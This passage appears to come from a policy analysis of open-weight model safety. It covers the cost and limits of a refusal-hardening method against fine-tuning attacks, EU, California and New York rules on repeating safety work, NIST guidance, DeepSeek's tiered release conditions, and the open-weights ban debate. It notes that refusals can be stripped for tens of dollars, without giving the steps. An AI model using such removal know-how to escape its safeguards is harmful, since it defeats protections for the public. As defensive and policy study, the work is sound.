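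DDO and Refusal Aliases also work only if attackers can't get the original weights, because anyone who has the unedited checkpoint can use it instead. Truong therefore recommends that developers apply his method before a model's first release, and Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the hardened version. A platform could harden a new derivative when it is uploaded, but this would do little to stop a hostile user if the uploader had already published the original elsewhere.

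DDO may also be harder to apply to large models. Muhamed and colleagues tested it on 13 models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, all of which use every neuron for every token. Many leading open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their neurons for each token. A decoy would do nothing if it were in an expert that the model doesn't select for a harmful prompt, so the method would probably need a different way of choosing neurons.

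### The saving after tuning

The claim that DDO takes 30 to 450 times less compute than the trained defences compares single runs and leaves out the search for good settings, which was much larger for DDO. For each of the main models, a program tried 30 combinations of layers, β, s, λ, gradient step size and number of passes through the prompts, 15 with replacement and 15 with addition. At two minutes each, these runs take an hour. Each trained defence was tried at three settings, with up to two further attempts, one of them twice as long as usual.

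Muhamed and colleagues report about ten minutes of tuning for each of seven further models. That allows only about five two-minute runs per model, so they probably searched less widely. The table shows the saving recalculated both ways.

| What is counted | DDO | Circuit Breakers | LAT | DDO's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 2 minutes | 1 hour | 15 hours | 30 to 450 times |
| 30 DDO runs, three settings for the others | 1 hour | 3 hours | 45 hours | 3 to 45 times |
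| 30 DDO runs, all five attempts for the others | 1 hour | 6 hours | 90 hours | 6 to 90 times |
| Ten minutes of DDO tuning, three settings for the others | 10 minutes | 3 hours | 45 hours | 18 to 270 times |
| Ten minutes of DDO tuning, all five attempts for the others | 10 minutes | 6 hours | 90 hours | 36 to 540 times |

The lower figures are fairer for the main models because Muhamed and colleagues used the 30-run search on them. If ten minutes is generally enough, the original claim is about right. But the trained defences might also do well with a single setting on some models, and a user who tried only that setting would save time too.

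These times still exclude testing, which the search program needs after every run to measure success. If every run were tested with the five-minute set of basic attacks, DDO's 30 runs would take 3.5 hours, slightly more than the 3.25 hours for three settings of Circuit Breakers. Three settings of LAT would take just over 45 hours. A quicker test during tuning would restore much of DDO's advantage.

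The search also raises the earlier estimate of 112 A100-hours for a hosting platform to harden all 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B. With 30 runs per model, the total is 3,353 hours, or about $6,700 at $2 an hour, the same as running Circuit Breakers once on each model. With ten minutes of tuning per model, the total is about 559 hours, or $1,100.

A platform could avoid most of this by tuning DDO once on the original chat model and reusing the settings for its derivatives. Muhamed and colleagues tuned every model separately, and the best settings varied widely between families, with β ranging from 1.3 to 6.4. Derivatives of one model are much more alike, so shared settings might work, but this would need testing on real fine-tunes.

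A developer of a very large model would save little relative to its other costs. If run times grow in proportion to parameter count, a 30-run search on a trillion-parameter model would take about 125 A100-hours and cost $250. Three settings of the trained defences would cost between $750 and $11,250. DDO would save between $500 and $11,000 per release, compared with the $124,000 estimated earlier for one week of a safety team's time.

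## Does anyone have to repeat the safety work for each release?

No law in the European Union, California or New York requires developers to repeat safety training for each open-weight release. EU law comes closest, because developers of the models trained with the most computing power must assess and reduce those models' risks, and a significant update can require a new assessment before release. The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure, and their thresholds exclude almost all open-weight models. DeepSeek published its own conditions in December 2026 but removed them from its website the next day.

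### The EU's computing threshold

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 53, a developer that puts one on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. None of the four duties requires the developer to train the model to refuse requests.

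Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence limits who may use it or for what purpose. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 might not qualify, since its licence requires very large companies to pass a security review before they host the model for others.

The safety duties are in Article 55, which covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including with adversarial prompts, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open-weight models are not exempt from these duties. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it does pose such a risk.

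The first three figures below are estimates by Epoch AI. The other two apply the formula of six operations per parameter per token.

| Open-weight model | Training operations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| GLM-4.7, December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% |
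| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Perhaps 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 160% |

The GLM-5 figure is fairly solid, because Z.ai has said that the model uses 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The Kimi K3 figure is a guess based on two assumptions. The first is that Moonshot trained K3 on about 30 trillion tokens, the number Epoch AI's estimate implies for K2.5. The second is that K3 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as K2.5 does, which would be about 90 billion of its 2.8 trillion. With 30 trillion training tokens, K3 would cross the threshold if it used more than 56 billion parameters per token.

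The leading open models of last winter were probably all below the threshold, but the largest ones released since then are probably above it. Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, with four times as many parameters as GLM-5, would cross it if its training used only 46% more computing than GLM-5's. Updates can also push a model over the threshold, because the Act counts all the training a developer has done on it, including any after pretraining.

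### When an EU model changes

The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as a single model. By that definition, GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 are probably later stages of GLM-5. The developer's duties continue through all of them, but a new version number alone does not restart the process.

Developers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document, to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs it writes a report for the EU's AI Office explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. If further training materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, and this undermines the explanation, the signatory must redo the full risk assessment and update the report. If the change is deliberate, it must finish both before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months,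 with some exceptions.

Minor updates need less safety work. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) has written a sample safety framework, based mainly on the Code, with a separate category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The framework also includes points during development that trigger either quick or full tests. A compressed copy or a small bug fix could probably go through the quicker process. GLM-5.3 probably could not, if the Act covered it, because its ability to build working attacks grew so much.

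This could slow down a fast developer. The Code suggests that 20 business days, or four weeks, is enough time for an evaluation team to test for most risks. Four weeks of testing would take up 40% of Z.ai's average interval between versions (70 days) and 55% of its shortest (51 days). Z.ai could do some of the testing during training, but it would still have to check the final version.

The Code lists training a model to refuse as one of several possible safeguards, along with filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages. The safeguards a developer chooses must withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and suit the way it distributes the model. This is hard for open-weight models because no known hardening method withstands determined fine-tuning. A developer would therefore probably have to show that the model is acceptably safe even without its refusals,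 and repeating ordinary refusal training for each version would not be enough to show that.

It is unclear how far these rules reach Chinese developers in practice. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Google and Mistral but no Chinese developer. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies.

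### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, say to what extent outside evaluators took part, and publish a general framework for managing these risks.

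The law does not define "substantially modified", so a developer has some freedom to decide whether an update needs a new report. It also does not set a minimum safety standard or a waiting period. A developer that has already done its tests can publish the report on release day.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days.

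Neither law affects many open models. Kimi K2.5 took about 6% of the computing power set as the threshold, and even Kimi K3 is guessed to have taken only 16%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also far below the threshold. A large company can therefore be required to file a report for its closed flagship model but not for an open model that anyone can alter.

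### People who modify a model

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the safety duties also apply. If nobody outside the developer can estimate how much computing power the original took, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead.

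Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for modifying it is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The example fine-tune used earlier to estimate costs takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and would have to be 500,000 times larger to make its author a provider. At $2 per A100-hour, a modification that large would cost more than $1 million in computing alone.

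Microsoft would not have become a provider by retraining DeepSeek-R1 either. By the rough estimate given earlier, the retraining took 10²⁰ operations, while the threshold, a third of R1's training compute, is about 1.3 × 10²⁴, some 13,000 times more. Only something close to new pretraining would count. For example, Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking and K2.5 differ by 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 38% of the earlier model's training compute. If an outside company had done that work, it would have become a provider.

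The rule spares hobbyists and small companies from duties they could not meet. But it leaves a safety gap, because the computing power used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Someone can remove a model's refusals for tens of dollars without taking on any duties under these provisions, though other laws still apply to what people do with the modified model.

California's law has a similar effect. It applies only to developers who have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, which excludes almost everyone who publishes a derivative model.

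### Hosting platforms

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the person or company that developed and uploaded it, not the platform that hosts it, such as Hugging Face. The platform therefore has no duty under the Act's rules for general-purpose models to test or harden the thousands of derivatives it distributes.

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the second draft of its guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, which treats managing misuse as a job for the whole supply chain. The draft extends its recommendations beyond the original developers to others, including platforms that host models. The guidance is voluntary, so it can slow uploads only if a platform decides to act on it.

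### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. By the next day the document had disappeared from the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based on copies saved by users. It is unclear whether the policy still applies. If it does, it is the most detailed set of release conditions from a leading Chinese developer of open models.

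DeepSeek assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The Code of Practice singles out nearly the same four, adding radiological and nuclear weapons. This suggests DeepSeek had European rules in mind, although its red lines come from a Chinese framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and places it in one of three tiers. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the conditions:

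| Tier | Capability in that risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin |

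A red line is a level of risk that the developer considers intolerable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by the Shanghai laboratory, describes an earlier version of the Chinese framework that also has yellow lines as early warnings. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. DeepSeek only has to record this margin internally, so outsiders may be unable to check whether it is large enough. The company says that its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

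Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assesses separately whether it can offer a model through its website or programming interface and whether it can publish the model's weights. A model could pass as a hosted service, where the company controls the filters, and fail as a download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that even an L1 model must be tested without those filters if DeepSeek plans to release its weights.

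Testing a model without filters does not show how a copy would behave after someone removed its refusals. The L2 conditions partly address this problem by prioritising safeguards that still work after release. In practice, this favours filtered training data and hardened weights over safeguards that DeepSeek can run only on its own servers.

The policy also covers updates in more detail than the state laws do. DeepSeek promises to assess its models during training, at deployment and at major version updates. If a model's safety results fall unexpectedly, the company will look for the cause and adjust the training data, training strategy or detection methods, according to 观察者网. This comes closer than any of the laws to a promise to repeat safety training, but DeepSeek would retrain only after a bad result. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can also pause the release, substitute another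 version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

One weakness is that a model's tier depends on its competitors' scores. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test, the closed frontier is at 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 65. The new model is in L2 and needs committee approval. If a rival then publishes an open model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. The strictest tier may also seldom apply as long as open models trail closed ones.

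DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep safety promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. DeepSeek did commission an outside assessment of a version of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November.

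The policy promises a model card with every release that summarizes the safety results and explains why the model is being released. That would be a real change for the industry. Of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, only 3.6%, or about 31, came with published safety results, according to a SemiAnalysis count cited by Actualno. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes how seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had already promised in December 2024 to test for severe threats and be open about their models' limitations.

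In February 2025, Meta similarly said it would withhold a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level, and stop work on a critical-risk model until it was less dangerous. Techzine's *Meta will not disclose high-risk and highly critical AI models* reports that Meta left the classification to internal and external researchers because it considered the available tests too unreliable.

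### What each rule demands

| Rule | Safety training | Testing | Disclosure | Could it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | No | No | Yes | Hardly |
| EU, systemic risk, under the Code | One option | Yes, again after major changes | Mostly to the AI Office | Yes, by weeks |
| California and New York | No | Large developers set their own | Yes | Hardly |
| EU, typical fine-tunes | No | No | No | No |
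| NIST draft, platforms | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | Only if a platform chooses |
| DeepSeek's policy | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes | Yes, or prevent it |

### The dispute over open weights

KrASIA reports that the Trump administration also floated a much blunter rule, a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and that American technology companies large and small objected. In July 2026, more than 70 companies backed an open letter against prohibiting open weights. They argued that defenders need capable models too, and that outsiders can't repair models they can't inspect.

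Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. He concludes that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. His argument is for holding back particular models or skills, which would leave most open-weight releases unaffected.

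Others worry about who makes the models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat. But a US ban would not remove copies already downloaded, and foreign attackers would have no reason to obey it. It would mostly affect American companies and researchers who follow the law.

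Uneven rules create a different problem. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web). Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* says that American closed models had to clear hurdles that Chinese open models of roughly equal danger did not. If this continues, precautions could put American developers at a disadvantage without keeping the capability from anyone. The essay also considers a more hopeful possibility, that China will become reluctant to release models without guardrails once they are truly dangerous. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) observed that people had been predicting such a turn since DeepSeek's R1, yet the open releases kept coming. DeepSeek's policy, though published only briefly, is some evidence for the hopeful view.

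The alternative to a ban is to set conditions for release, but people disagree about who should judge whether a developer has met them. OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become before releasing it, but Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the company used its own framework, had no outside oversight and measured against a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Just Security, a law and policy forum, favours external audits and published model reports, partly so that a handful of executives don't make these decisions alone.

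The letter's arguments against prohibition are much weaker against conditions of this kind, because defenders would still get the models, though some weeks later. The effect on the pace of releases would depend mostly on where the threshold is. Requiring outside testing of any model that exceeds the strongest open one in a dangerous skill would affect perhaps a few releases a year across all developers, whereas requiring every modified checkpoint to be retrained would burden thousands of people who have neither the original data nor the means to test the result.
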